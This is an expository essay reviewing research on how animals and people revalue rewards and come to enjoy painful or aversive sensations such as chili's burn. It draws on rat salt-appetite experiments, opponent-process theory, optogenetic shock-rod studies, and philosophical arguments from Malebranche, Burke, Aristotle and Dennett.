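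This explains why the rat's response to the brine changes but not, by itself, why its response to the lever does. Suppose a rat at level 10 receives the three-unit drink after every appearance of the lever. If it stores only the rewards, the lever acquires a value of −3. When the rat's level falls to 6, the drink would now give a reward of +3, but the lever's stored value stays at −3 until the rat drinks again. A rat that approaches the lever before then must have stored something else, such as the amount of salt that usually follows.

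*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of this kind. The model keeps a separate prediction for each type of outcome, such as food, water or salt, and weights each by the animal's current need. In the example, the lever predicts three units of salt. At level 10 each unit is worth −1, so the lever is worth −3. At level 6 each unit is worth +1, so the lever's value becomes +3 as soon as the rat's state changes.

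When Millidge and colleagues simulated the Dead Sea experiment, their learner approached the salt lever immediately, whereas a standard model-free learner kept avoiding it. Their learner needs only a running estimate of how much salt to expect. It does not plan or store the fact that salt comes directly after the lever. A model-free system can therefore produce the reversal if it stores predicted amounts of salt instead of a single record of past reward. The researchers had to assume that rats are born with a system for tracking salt, which is plausible because they need salt to survive.

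There is some evidence that the brain keeps separate predictions for different types of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey as it saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as its value to the monkey. The sample is small, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

The model has more difficulty with Dickinson and Balleine's rats, because a rat that has stored how much fluid follows a lever press should press more the first time it is thirsty. Millidge and colleagues also describe a version in which animals learn little about things they do not need at the time, so rats trained while hungry might have learned little about the fluid they got from the lever. But that would not easily explain why drinking sugar water while thirsty, before they had ever seen the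 lever, was enough to make them press it.

### A matter of delay

A complete explanation has to show why rats adjust at once to a new need in one experiment but not in the other. According to Byrnes, the main difference may be how soon the rat expects the taste.

He distinguishes two kinds of prediction in the brain. One is a general estimate of how good a plan or situation is, based on how similar ones have turned out. The other kind, which he calls *visceral predictions*, concerns particular bodily events, such as salt arriving in the mouth. These go to inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose response depends on the body's state. He suggests that one of these circuits in effect follows the rule that if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, whatever is happening is good.

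On this account, the salt lever makes the rat expect salt whether or not it is short of it, and only the inborn response to that expectation changes. Evolution has built the value of salt during a shortage into the rat's brain, so the rat does not have to learn it. An older experiment cited by Dayan and Berridge is consistent with this. Rats without a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with planning, still changed their response to something they had learned about salt when they became short of it.

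Byrnes proposes that visceral predictions fade quickly if there is a delay, a distraction or an extra step before the outcome. In the Dead Sea experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it retracted. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to the compartment that held the drink, and open a flap. When a rat was deciding whether to press, the drink was too remote to produce a strong visceral prediction, so the rat had to rely on its general estimate, which included no experience of sugar water during thirst.

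The best evidence for this view comes from how rats used the flap. In an early experiment on hunger, Balleine noticed that rats trained to press the lever while hungry kept pressing often when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. Within the same session, the same animals adjusted how often they opened the flap, the action closest to the food, but not how often they pressed the lever.

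The flap may have smelled of food, in which case the rats were reacting to a smell rather than a prediction. However, Byrnes reports that Balleine, Dickinson and colleagues examined the effect more systematically in 1995 and found that experience of the food in the new state mattered only slightly for actions immediately before the outcome, but more for earlier actions.

Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon when he set off, but the thought of it still attracted him from a distance.

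In January 2026 Byrnes added a correction to his account. After gagging on watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy just thinking about it, so at least in people, some visceral predictions can extend further into the future than Byrnes had first suggested. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a theory in which predictions survive some delays but not others is compatible with many results.

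### Cues and actions

The more usual explanation is that animals evaluate Pavlovian cues and instrumental actions differently. Robinson and Berridge argue that a cue activates a memory of a particular sensation, such as saltiness, and that the brain evaluates this sensation according to the body's current state. But when a rat decides whether to perform an action, it relies on its memory of how good the result was, and that memory can't change until the rat tastes the result in its new state.

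Dayan and Berridge note that drugs that block dopamine weaken the pull of a Pavlovian cue, whereas amphetamine strengthened the pull of a cue for sugar. Rats can still learn the new value of an outcome by tasting it while a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. The two processes therefore seem to use different brain mechanisms, although this does not show that one handles all cues and the other all actions.

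Dayan and Berridge also discuss a third possibility, which Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005. A thirsty rat may be able to work out that sugar water has become more valuable, but be uncertain because it has never been in this situation before. Its old habits, which take no account of its thirst, then control its behaviour. Tasting the drink removes the uncertainty, and the new value then controls its behaviour instead. A rat may be more certain about a cue than about an action, because with an action it must also judge whether the action will work.

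The original experiments don't show whether delay or the type of learning explains their different results, because they differed in both. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue followed immediately by salt, while the lever for sugar water required an action and the drink came later. The experiments also involved different needs. Salt may be a special case, since Verharen and colleagues know of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state.

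The rat opens the flap to get food, which seems to favour Byrnes's view, but it may also be drawn to the place where food arrives. In that case its approach is partly Pavlovian, and the flap does not settle the matter. Dayan and Berridge treat a similar behaviour, putting the head into a food dish, as a response to a cue.

Experiments with chains of cues provide some support for Byrnes. If a light predicts food and a tone predicts the light, changing the food's value immediately affects the animal's response to the light but has less effect on its response to the tone. Both cues are Pavlovian, so something else must explain the difference, possibly how close each cue is to the food. Dayan and Berridge themselves suggest that cues and actions may both become harder to revalue the further they are from the outcome. They also leave open whether the immediate revaluation of cues works only over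 short intervals.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas shows how easily an observer can mistake one process for the other. In Byrnes's simplified description, one door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the lever opened the door to the plain water. When the researchers made the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. They pressed it more than rats with enough salt would have, and more still if they had drunk more salt water during training.

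If the rats had been pressing because they remembered that the lever produced salt water, only the first group should have pressed more. Being in a cage where they had tasted salt apparently excited all of them, and the lever was there to press. Both explanations are consistent with this result, since the cage is a Pavlovian cue and was present when the rats tasted the salt. But the result does suggest that a need for salt is not enough to make rats revalue a particular action without further experience.

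To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary delay and type of learning independently, while keeping the liquid and the bodily need the same. They could repeat the Dead Sea experiment with a gap of, for example, 20 seconds between the lever's retraction and the arrival of the salt. If delay is what matters, salt-depleted rats should be much less attracted to the lever. If what matters is that the lever is a Pavlovian cue, they should still approach it, provided that the gap had not prevented them from learning what it predicted. To check that it hadn't, researchers would need to confirm that rats trained with and without the gap avoided the lever equally before the injection.

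The matching test would use an action with an immediate result. Hungry rats could push a single rod to the left for a squirt of sugar water into the mouth, or to the right for a squirt of liquid food. Because the rod is the same for both, the sight of it could not favour either direction. The researchers would then make the rats thirsty and disconnect the rod. Byrnes's account implies that the rats should push it to the left more often straight away, at least if thirst works like a need for salt. If actions always depend on remembered value, the rats should show no preference until they have tasted the sugar water while thirsty.

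## Can pain or bitterness become a pleasure?

A sodium-deprived rat enjoys brine because its body needs the salt. People have no such need for the burn of chili peppers, but *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026) cites an estimate that one in four people eats hot peppers every day. Many of them disliked chili when they first tried it. Psychologists call this change from an innate or established dislike to a liking *hedonic reversal*.

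When someone willingly does something painful, they may want something else, such as a tattoo, enough to accept the pain. They may no longer feel the pain, like a guitarist whose fingertips have hardened with practice. Or they may enjoy the pain itself. We can tell these cases apart by imagining that the pain is gone and everything else is the same. The tattooed customer would be glad, the guitarist would notice no difference, and the person who enjoyed the pain would be disappointed.

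Relief complicates this test. A man who feels wonderful when his headache lifts would not have had that pleasure without the headache, but he never enjoyed the headache itself. So we also need to know whether the pleasure comes during the pain or after it.

### Chili in Mexico and the United States

Chili contains capsaicin, which activates a receptor that normally responds to heat. The mouth feels as if it were burning, even if the food is cold, but the pepper does not harm it.

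In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) studied how people come to like this feeling. They interviewed people in Mexico and the United States, watched Mexican families at meals, and measured how much chili people could detect, tolerate and enjoy. They concluded that people who like chili still feel the burn, and have come to like the same sensation that puts others off.

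In the Mexican village, virtually everyone over five or six liked the burn. Among children aged 5 to 16, the older ones tolerated more of it. Rozin and Schiller suggest that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili is enough to produce the liking. But village children ate their chili at family meals with people who enjoyed it, so the researchers could not separate the effect of eating chili from that of the company.

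Genes, as well as upbringing, affect how much people like pungent food. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022) describes a study of 331 Finnish twins in which genetic differences accounted for between 18 and 58 percent of the variation in this liking, depending on the measure.

### Rats, dogs and chimpanzees

Rozin noticed that none of the animals in a village preferred chili, even though they ate it every day in discarded leftovers, according to Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010). This suggests that eating chili repeatedly is not enough to create a liking for it.

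In five experiments published in 1979, Rozin, Gruss and Berk tested whether rats could learn to prefer chili. Some rats had chili in their food for up to 11 months and still did not prefer it. The researchers also made rats deficient in a vitamin and let them recover after eating chili-flavoured food. Seven such pairings weakened their aversion to chili.

Exposure alone therefore had much less effect than a few pairings of chili with recovery from illness. One possible reason is that an animal can use a flavour to identify nourishing food if the flavour appears only before recovery, as the chili did, but not if all its food has that flavour. This would also explain why rats can learn to prefer a bitter or sour taste when only that taste comes with nutrients.

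As with the rats that drank cherry for its calories, the weakened aversion is not evidence that these rats enjoyed the burn. They may still have found it painful but put up with it because the food made them better.

Social contact may also help animals acquire a preference for spicy food. Rozin and the chimpanzee specialist Keith Kennel reported such preferences in two domesticated chimpanzees, and in 1989 Bennett Galef described a lasting social influence on rats' preferences for piquant food. These findings count against the idea that only humans can learn to choose chili, but two chimpanzees are a very small sample, and choosing spicy food doesn't show that an animal enjoys the burn.

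### Do chili lovers feel less?

Chili lovers may enjoy the food because they have damaged or dulled their nerves and feel less burn. Capsaicin does reduce sensitivity for a time. Siebert and colleagues explain that the burn builds up when people eat chili in quick succession, but after a break of at least two and a half to five minutes, the next dose feels weaker. They add that this effect can last up to a day.

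Regular chili eaters also report a weaker burn from the same amount of capsaicin. Siebert and colleagues review a study by Lawless and colleagues in which people who ate chili rated the burn 5.8 on average, and people who didn't eat it rated it 15.0. Some of this difference may reflect how people use rating scales. Someone who has eaten a ghost pepper might call a jalapeño mild even if it burns her as much as it burns anyone else. People who were less sensitive from the start may also have found chili easier to like.

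In detection tests, Rozin and Schiller found that American chili likers needed somewhat more chili to detect it, but the difference between Mexicans and Americans was slight and not statistically significant. If people liked chili mainly because they were less sensitive to it, the Mexican villagers, nearly all of whom eat it daily, should have differed more from the Americans.

Stevenson and Yeomans (also summarised by Siebert and colleagues) gave 12 people a spicy meal once a week for five weeks, and the participants came to find the meals more pleasant. Their liking was positively correlated with how strongly they felt the burn, the opposite of what we would expect if they had come to like the meals by losing sensitivity. The sample is tiny, and people can grow fond of a new dish whether or not it contains chili, but the result fits the behaviour of chili lovers, who keep adding hot sauce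 until the food burns.

Reduced sensitivity to the burn of spicy food probably helps people come to enjoy it. A beginner who finds a dish unbearable cannot notice anything else about it, and a weaker burn may let her eat enough to start liking it. But this would only remove an obstacle to pleasure, and would not explain why the burn makes the food better.

### Is the burn itself pleasant?

The best evidence on this point comes from *Some like it hot* (Rozin, Ebert and Schull, 1982), which tracked the moment-to-moment pleasure of 40 people eating cheese and potato crackers with different amounts of chili. According to Siebert and colleagues, the burn increased the pleasure of the cracker during the first minute, while its flavour was still pleasant. The more people liked chili in general, the stronger the burn that could improve the cracker. People who liked chili only a little enjoyed only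 a weak burn.

These people enjoyed the cracker more with the burn than without it, so they were not just putting up with the burn to eat the cracker. They also felt the pleasure while their mouths were burning. Since taking the pain away would have reduced their pleasure, this is good evidence that something painful had become part of what they enjoyed.

It is less clear that they would enjoy the burn by itself. Chili may improve a cracker the way salt improves soup, even though few people want a spoonful of salt. Siebert and colleagues describe another experiment in which 32 people rated a series of increasingly strong capsaicin samples and liked them more as the series went on. However, the stronger samples always came later, so participants may have been getting used to the samples instead of enjoying the stronger burn.

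### Good food and good company

The burn of chili might have become pleasant because it usually came with other things people liked. Chili enlivens bland staples such as maize and beans, it comes with calories, and people often eat it with family or friends. Rozin and Schiller consider all three explanations. In the WNYC interview *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?*, Rozin attributed differences in liking largely to how much other people have taught or pressured us to eat chili.

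If a diner associates chili with his grandmother's cooking, he might accept the burn while still disliking it, or the pairing might make the burn itself pleasant, as a neutral face becomes more likeable after appearing with an attractive one. The crackers in Rozin's experiment had no such association, so the burn itself had apparently acquired some appeal that persisted in the laboratory.

The reasons people give are more mixed. In a study that Siebert and colleagues describe, 67 percent of Korean participants said they liked spicy sauces because the heat increased their appetite, and 38 percent because it relieved stress. These benefits could outweigh an unpleasant burn. But people are often poor at explaining their own tastes, and someone who enjoys the burn might mention appetite because it sounds more sensible.

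Pairing does not easily explain why chili differs from milder seasonings. Oregano also comes with good food and good company, but people don't take pride in how much of it they can tolerate. Pairing also doesn't explain why the village dogs did not come to like chili, since the scraps nourished them too. The dogs may have lacked the right company, or all their scraps may have contained chili. The rats' recovery from vitamin deficiency shows that pairing can reduce an aversion, but the human liking for chili seems to require more than pairing.

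### The pleasure of a harmless threat

Rozin suggests that people enjoy the burn partly because it is unpleasant. Capsaicin sets off the body's warning system, so diners' eyes water, their noses run and they sweat. But they know that nothing bad will happen, and they enjoy being able to overrule their bodies. Rozin calls this *benign masochism*. It would also explain why people ride roller coasters, watch horror films and take very hot baths.

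According to a psychology teaching video from Macmillan, Rozin found that people most like the pepper just below the one they find intolerable, and he holds that thrill-seekers must feel safe to enjoy themselves. This preference for peppers near the limit is hard to explain if people merely tolerate the burn, and makes more sense if the threat adds to the pleasure. But people who love hot food would naturally choose something close to their limit anyway, since they have to stop somewhere.

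*Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) reports that, for each of 29 activities that most people initially find unpleasant, substantial numbers of students and online volunteers said they enjoyed that activity. The activities fell into groups, including sad experiences, fear, exhaustion, pain, disgust, food that burns the mouth, strong alcoholic drinks and bitter tastes. Someone who likes one activity in a group tends to like others in the same group, so there is no single taste for unpleasantness that covers them all.

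People who like a bitter drink may not enjoy its bitterness. A coffee drinker may like the aroma, want the caffeine and put up with the bitterness, or she may have stopped noticing it. If she sends back a cup because it isn't bitter enough, she probably enjoys the bitterness. Questionnaire answers about whether people like coffee, beer or tonic water don't distinguish between these possibilities.

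Benign masochism predicts that chili should appeal to people who like excitement, and some evidence supports this. Uçuk and Spence report that Americans who seek out intense sensations eat and like more spicy food. However, liking for spicy food was not directly related to behavior in a risk-taking game. In Mexico, they say, eating chili has more to do with culture than personality. Thrill-seeking alone is unlikely to explain why virtually every adult in a village likes chili.

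PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* describes a study in which people more disposed to benign masochism had a stronger preference for intense, negative experiences. This finding is nearly circular, because benign masochism means enjoying unpleasant experiences. It shows that the disposition is fairly consistent, but not that enjoying a false alarm causes it.

A larger gap in Rozin's theory is that it does not predict which false alarms people will learn to enjoy. Knowing that a threat is harmless is evidently not enough, because a beginner who sees everyone else at the table eating chili knows it is harmless and still hates it. Her body may have to learn this through repeated experience, or the knowledge may help only once the burn has become bearable. Many harmless things, such as the smell of rotten meat, also never become enjoyable to most people.

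If he is right, it is also a little misleading to say that chili eaters enjoy pain, because they may be enjoying their mastery over it. They would still be disappointed if the burn disappeared, just as a climber would be if someone installed a lift, even though she may not enjoy the ache in her arms. The cracker experiment is evidence that the burn adds to pleasure while people feel it, but we can't tell from it whether they enjoy the sensation or withstanding it.

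### Pleasure when the pain stops

In another theory, most of the pleasure comes after the pain. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the brain automatically opposes strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, to return towards neutral. They begin with a woman who finds a lump in her breast. She is terrified at first, then less afraid but still tense. When her doctor tells her that the lump is harmless, she is euphoric for a few hours and then returns to normal.

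They describe the same sequence in many other cases:

1. When the stimulus begins, the feeling rises quickly to a peak.
2. The feeling weakens, although the stimulus is as strong as before.
3. It settles at a steady level and stays there while the stimulus lasts.
4. When the stimulus ends, a contrasting feeling appears and reaches its own peak.
5. The contrasting feeling fades, and the person returns to normal.

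Two processes produce this sequence. One follows the stimulus closely, starting and stopping with it. The other produces the opposite feeling, but builds up and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the sum of the two. When the stimulus stops, the opposing process continues alone for a while, producing the contrasting feeling.

Solomon and Corbit add that the opposing process grows stronger with use and weaker with disuse. Suppose that a painful stimulus always produces an unpleasant feeling of −10, and that the opposing process reaches +2 on the first few occasions but +7 after many. The person then feels:

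| | Opposing process | Steady level during the pain | Just after the pain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few times | +2 | −8 | +2 |
| After many times | +7 | −3 | +7 |

With repetition, the pain becomes easier to bear and the relief more intense. According to the theory, this can happen without the person associating the pain with anything else.

Solomon and Corbit's evidence includes experiments in which dogs received ten-second shocks. During the first shocks, a dog shrieked, struggled and soiled itself, and when released, it moved about cautiously. After many days of the same treatment, it whined during the shocks but no longer seemed terrified. When released, it raced around the room, jumped up at people and wagged its tail.

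The dogs' heart rates changed in a similar way. The first shocks could raise a dog's heart rate by 150 beats a minute. When the shock stopped, the rate fell as much as 20 or 30 beats below normal, then recovered within a minute. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the rate, but after they stopped it sometimes fell more than 50 beats below normal and took two to five minutes to recover.

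First-time parachutists are often terrified during the jump and look stunned for several minutes after landing. Experienced parachutists are tense or eager before they jump and exhilarated afterwards, sometimes for hours. However, people who hate their first jumps tend to give up, so some experienced parachutists may have enjoyed jumping more than most from the beginning. Experienced parachutists have also learned to expect a safe landing and an admiring audience.

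In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980), Solomon, one of the theory's original authors, wrote of "the benefits of pain", meaning benefits that come from its after-effects. A parachutist may come to love jumping because of how she feels on the ground, and the later pleasure would then outweigh her fear in the air. Under the theory, the fear may also shrink, but it never becomes joy.

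For this reason the theory fits chili poorly. It predicts that pleasure will peak after the burn has gone, but people who ate the spicy crackers reported greater pleasure during the first minute. It also implies that frequent exposure should be enough to produce a strong, pleasant after-effect, so rats that ate chili for months should have learned that something good followed it. They still didn't prefer it, though the burn may have been too mild or too continuous for relief to develop.

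### Learning to like the end of pain

Relief from pain can make something else attractive, even if it does not make the pain itself pleasant. Hiromu Tanimoto and colleagues showed this with fruit flies in 2004. Flies that smelled an odour just before an electric shock later avoided the odour. Other flies, which smelled the odour shortly after the shock, learned to approach it because it had become a cue for the shock's end.

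In 2010, Marta Andreatta and colleagues reported a comparable experiment with people. Participants saw one geometric shape before a painful shock and another after it. The researchers later showed the shapes without shocks and measured how strongly participants startled at a sudden noise. People generally startle more when something threatens them and less when they see something pleasant. Participants startled more when they saw the shape that had come before the shock and less when they saw the one that had come after it.

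When the researchers asked for ratings, however, participants rated both shapes negatively. They responded reflexively to the second shape as a sign of safety, but still associated it with an unpleasant experience. The shock did not become pleasant for either species. The animals and people learned about a cue whose value depended on the shock being bad.

A milder pain can bring relief if it replaces a worse one. Siri Leknes and colleagues tested this in 2013 by giving volunteers moderately painful heat in two situations. In one, the alternative was no pain, so the heat was the worst possible outcome. In the other, the alternative was intense pain, so the same heat was the best possible outcome. Volunteers rated the heat as unpleasant in the first situation but pleasant in the second.

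When the heat was good news, the volunteers' brains were less active in regions that usually respond to pain and more active in regions involved in reward. The heat may therefore have hurt less, as well as being more welcome. Either way, the volunteers had no reason to prefer moderate pain to none, and would presumably have let the researchers switch off the heat.

This result is more surprising than the flies' attraction to an odour, because people described a painful stimulus as pleasant while they were feeling it. Yet they seem to have enjoyed it only in comparison with something worse, whereas people who enjoy chili don't need such a comparison.

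### A shock that means dinner

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov and his colleagues turned a painful stimulus into a signal for food. In experiments by Maria Erofeeva, a hungry dog received an electric shock to the skin and then food. At first the shock made the dog struggle. After many pairings, the dog responded to the shock by turning towards the place where the food usually appeared, smacking its lips and salivating. The researchers found none of the usual signs of distress, even in the dog's pulse or breathing.

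Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, argued that learning can redirect a stimulus from the brain centre that has responded to it since birth to another centre, if the second centre is more powerful. On this account, the dog's hunger had to be stronger than its defensive reaction. But when the experimenters began shocking other parts of the skin, the food response eventually collapsed and the dogs defended themselves violently.

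If a dog merely put up with the shock to get the food, its heart would probably race. The missing signs of distress suggest that the shock had become less unpleasant, perhaps because the dog was paying attention to the coming meal. The collapse suggests that the dog could still react to the shock as a threat.

Neither observation shows that the dog liked being shocked. It would also have salivated at a metronome that came before food, and that wouldn't show that it liked the metronome. A better test would let a trained dog choose between food that followed a shock and the same food without one. If the dog chose the shock, that would be much more convincing evidence that pain had become a pleasure.

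### Rats that returned to a shock

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats attracted to a metal rod that shocked them when they touched it. The rats had received a gene that made neurons in the central amygdala respond to light. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, which stuck out of the cage wall, a laser activated these neurons through a fibre in its brain.

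Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with a dangerous object. The stimulated rats touched the rod an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They hovered over it, sniffed it and came back soon after each shock. About two-thirds nibbled it and received shocks to the mouth.

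When the researchers blocked the way to the shock rod with a large obstacle, the stimulated rats climbed over the obstacle about five times in a session. In a different cage with no rod, they worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the shock rod. They showed little interest in a similar rod that triggered the laser without the shock, or in a wooden block paired with the laser.

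Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment and found a stronger effect. Stimulated rats received about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for controls. Activating only the amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors produced the attraction, but activating either of two other groups of neurons did not.

The shock itself seems to have contributed to the rats' attraction to the rod that shocked them, rather than being something they only tolerated to get the laser. Any rat could have had the laser without the shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did so. The rod that gave only the laser was not especially attractive either. In a separate test, about 60 percent of the rats in the two attracted groups worked for the laser alone, a larger share than in the earlier study, but those that would not work for it touched the rod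 almost as often as the others.

### Did the rats enjoy it?

The rats may not have enjoyed the shock, or even fully felt it. The central amygdala can influence pain, so the laser might have dulled theirs. The rats still flinched, but a flinch is a quick reflex, and some human patients react to pain that they say does not bother them.

Both groups of researchers also point out that when they turned the laser off, the rats soon avoided the rod, as if they already knew that it hurt. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the rats usually touched the rod again and received a shock without the laser before avoiding it. Control rats learned to stay away after only one or two shocks, so the stimulated rats could have learned that day how unpleasant the rod was.

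When Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser back on the following day, the rats returned to the rod and received around 11 shocks. They did this even though they had already experienced the rod at its worst and had learned to avoid it.

The best evidence against a painkilling effect comes from another test, in which Warlow and colleagues paired the laser with a tone and an unavoidable shock to the feet. The stimulation made the rats freeze more, a sign of fear, when they heard the tone. If the laser had made shocks painless, the rats should have been less afraid. However, the foot shocks were stronger than those from the rod, and the researchers accept that the laser may have dulled pain in the mouths of a few rats.

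There is no good evidence that the rats liked the shocks. In an earlier experiment, stimulating the same region made rats pursue sugar more eagerly without increasing their facial signs of pleasure, so it is reasonable to say that the laser created wanting. Warlow and colleagues go further and suggest that their rats may be the strongest demonstration so far of wanting with no liking at all. That is plausible, but they inferred the absence of liking from flinches, fear and the sugar experiment, and did not measure liking while the rats were at the rod.

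The rats may not have wanted the shock either. Some held back a paw as though to avoid it, and then came too close. Warlow and colleagues distinguish between wanting a thing that hurts and wanting to be hurt, and the rats' behaviour fits the first. They seem to have been drawn to the rod itself, strongly enough to touch it despite the pain, even though, unlike the customer in the tattoo shop, they got nothing in return.

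Warlow and colleagues suggest that similar processes might contribute to addiction and to some cases of self-harm in people. Their experiment suggests this could happen but does not show that it does, because rats became attracted to the rod only when a laser activated their brains at exactly the right moment.

The experiment also suggests that craving chili is weak evidence of enjoying its burn. According to Siebert and colleagues, some Mexican villagers say they crave chili if they go without it for too long, but craving is a form of wanting, which the rats at the rod also showed strongly. There is better evidence of enjoyment in chili eaters' ratings of a cracker, which they found more pleasant while their mouths were burning.

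## Can the same stimulus please one person and pain another?

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes watching someone eat cauliflower with relish, though the faintest whiff of it makes Dennett feel sick. He wonders how anyone could enjoy that taste, and then it occurs to him that cauliflower probably tastes different to the other person.

The same stimulus can please one person and repel another, as the cauliflower does with the two diners. It is much harder to tell whether the same sensation can do this. If cauliflower tastes different to each diner, they may not disagree about any taste.

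The same stimulus can produce different sensations in different people. Dennett gives the example of phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that tastes very bitter to about three-quarters of people and like water to the rest. The difference is inherited. A stimulus can also taste different to the same person at different times. Orange juice tastes less sweet after a mouthful of pancakes and maple syrup, and a little coffee restores its sweetness.

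### Malebranche on honey

The French philosopher and theologian Nicolas Malebranche denied that one sensation could please some people and displease others. *Motions in the Body, Sensations in the Mind* sets out his reasoning in *The Search After Truth* (1674–75), which comes to this:

1. Everyone likes pleasant sensations.
2. A sensation that is pleasant to one person is pleasant to everyone who feels it.
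3. Honey pleases some people and not others.
4. Therefore honey does not give all of them the same sensation.

On this view, a man who says he likes bitter things and can't stand sweet ones has misdescribed himself. He should say he doesn't like honey, because honey does not taste sweet to him. Malebranche explained changes within one person in the same way, arguing that if a wine we usually enjoy is unpleasant when we are ill, the illness must have altered how it tastes.

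Malebranche also proposed a mechanism. He thought that objects strike the sense organs and the motion travels along the nerves to the brain, where the same motion always brings the same sensation. But no two people have identical organs, so the same honey sets off different motions in different brains. He likewise thought that some people prefer French music and others Italian because they differ in their ears, their blood and the fluid he believed flowed through their nerves.

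Nerves do not work as Malebranche supposed, but he was right that differences between people's organs can produce different sensations. His second step is the weak one, because it doesn't follow from the first. Everyone may like pleasant sensations even though different sensations are pleasant to different people, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. He needs a further premise, that a sensation alone determines how pleasant it is.

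He makes this premise very hard to test. He suspected that two people who both call something blue might be seeing different colours. If so, what people say is poor evidence of what they sense, and he can always attribute a difference in liking to a hidden difference in sensation. He would have to say that people who love chili do not feel the burn that others hate, even though chili lovers add sauce until it burns.

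### Burke on tobacco and vinegar

In *Essay On Taste*, the eighteenth-century statesman and writer Edmund Burke argued that anything that naturally gives one person pleasure must give pleasure to everyone. He assumed that the sense organs are nearly or exactly the same in all people, so whatever tastes sweet to one person tastes sweet to another. He reasoned that the same cause, acting in the same way on the same kind of creature, must have the same effect.

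His evidence is that everyone calls honey sweet, vinegar sour and aloes bitter, and that everyone finds sweetness pleasant and sourness and bitterness unpleasant. He adds that we all understand metaphors such as "a sour temper" and "a sweet disposition". The metaphors show only that the reaction is common. Newborns' responses to sugar and quinine are better evidence, because newborns have had little time to acquire tastes from other people.

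Burke knew that many adults prefer tobacco to sugar and vinegar to milk, and he attributed this to habit. His explanation resembles modern accounts of how people learn to like flavours. He thought people would have ignored tea, coffee, tobacco and opium if these had offered only their taste. People took them for their effects, and frequent use combined with a pleasant effect eventually made the taste pleasant too. The tobacco lover still knows that tobacco isn't sweet, and if he claimed that it tasted like sugar, Burke would conclude that his palate was disordered.

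Burke also suggests a test in which a man who has come to enjoy opium more than butter or honey is given squills, a nauseating medicine he has never tried. Burke predicts that the man will prefer the butter or honey to the squills, like anyone else, because habit has changed only his liking for opium. The essay doesn't report anyone trying this, and the prediction may be too neat, since people who like one bitter taste tend to like others.

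Burke holds that tobacco tastes the same to a smoker and a novice, but only the smoker enjoys it. If he is right, Malebranche's claim about honey is wrong. Although Burke set out to show that taste has a common standard, he accepts that habit can make the same sensation pleasant to one person and unpleasant to another.

His argument from cause and effect would hold for two people who were exactly alike, but no two people are. He defends the assumption that our senses agree by saying that doubting it would make all reasoning pointless. That is an exaggeration, since a quarter of humanity cannot taste the bitterness of phenol-thio-urea, and people can still reason despite this difference. He also risks making his claim untestable, because he can attribute any exception to habit or disease. To avoid this, he would need an independent way to find out which likings are natural.

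### What Aristotle left open

In book X, chapter 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that the same things delight some people and pain others. He is talking about things rather than sensations, so this need not contradict the two later writers. He adds that sweet things do not seem the same to someone with a fever as to someone in good health, which is close to Malebranche's example of the wine. He takes the judgement of a good person as the standard, much as we trust a healthy person about what is sweet, so he does not conclude that all tastes are equally good.

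Aristotle's remark therefore answers whether the same stimulus can please one person and pain another, but not whether the same sensation can. It counts against Malebranche only if two people who disagree about honey sometimes taste the same sweetness. Malebranche's argument requires that they never do, while Burke's requires that people are naturally alike in both what they taste and how they respond to it.

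These premises are hard to check because nobody can experience how honey tastes to someone else. Comparing one person's sensations at two different times might seem easier.

### Two coffee tasters

Dennett imagines two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to make sure the coffee always tastes the same. Both loved the coffee when they started but no longer like it.

Chase says that the coffee tastes the same to him as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his sensory system. He says he would still love the coffee if it tasted to him as it used to.

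Chase claims that the same sensation has gone from pleasant to unpleasant, which Malebranche thought impossible. Malebranche would have explained both men's cases as Sanborn explains his own, by saying that the sensation itself had changed.

Either man could be mistaken. The coffee's taste may have changed for Chase too gradually for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may remember the old coffee as better than it was, just as adults who return to their old school are surprised by how small the desks are. Or each man's taste and standards may both have shifted a little. Each is comparing today's sip with a memory, and he can't check that memory by tasting the coffee again.

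Dennett argues that introspection cannot settle which story is true for either man, but he allows that other evidence could help in extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee or wine in blind tastings a few minutes apart, we have little reason to trust what he says about six years ago. A fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds to his brain would support Sanborn's story. But most tests measure the combined result of what a man tastes and how he judges it, so they could not detect a small change in each.

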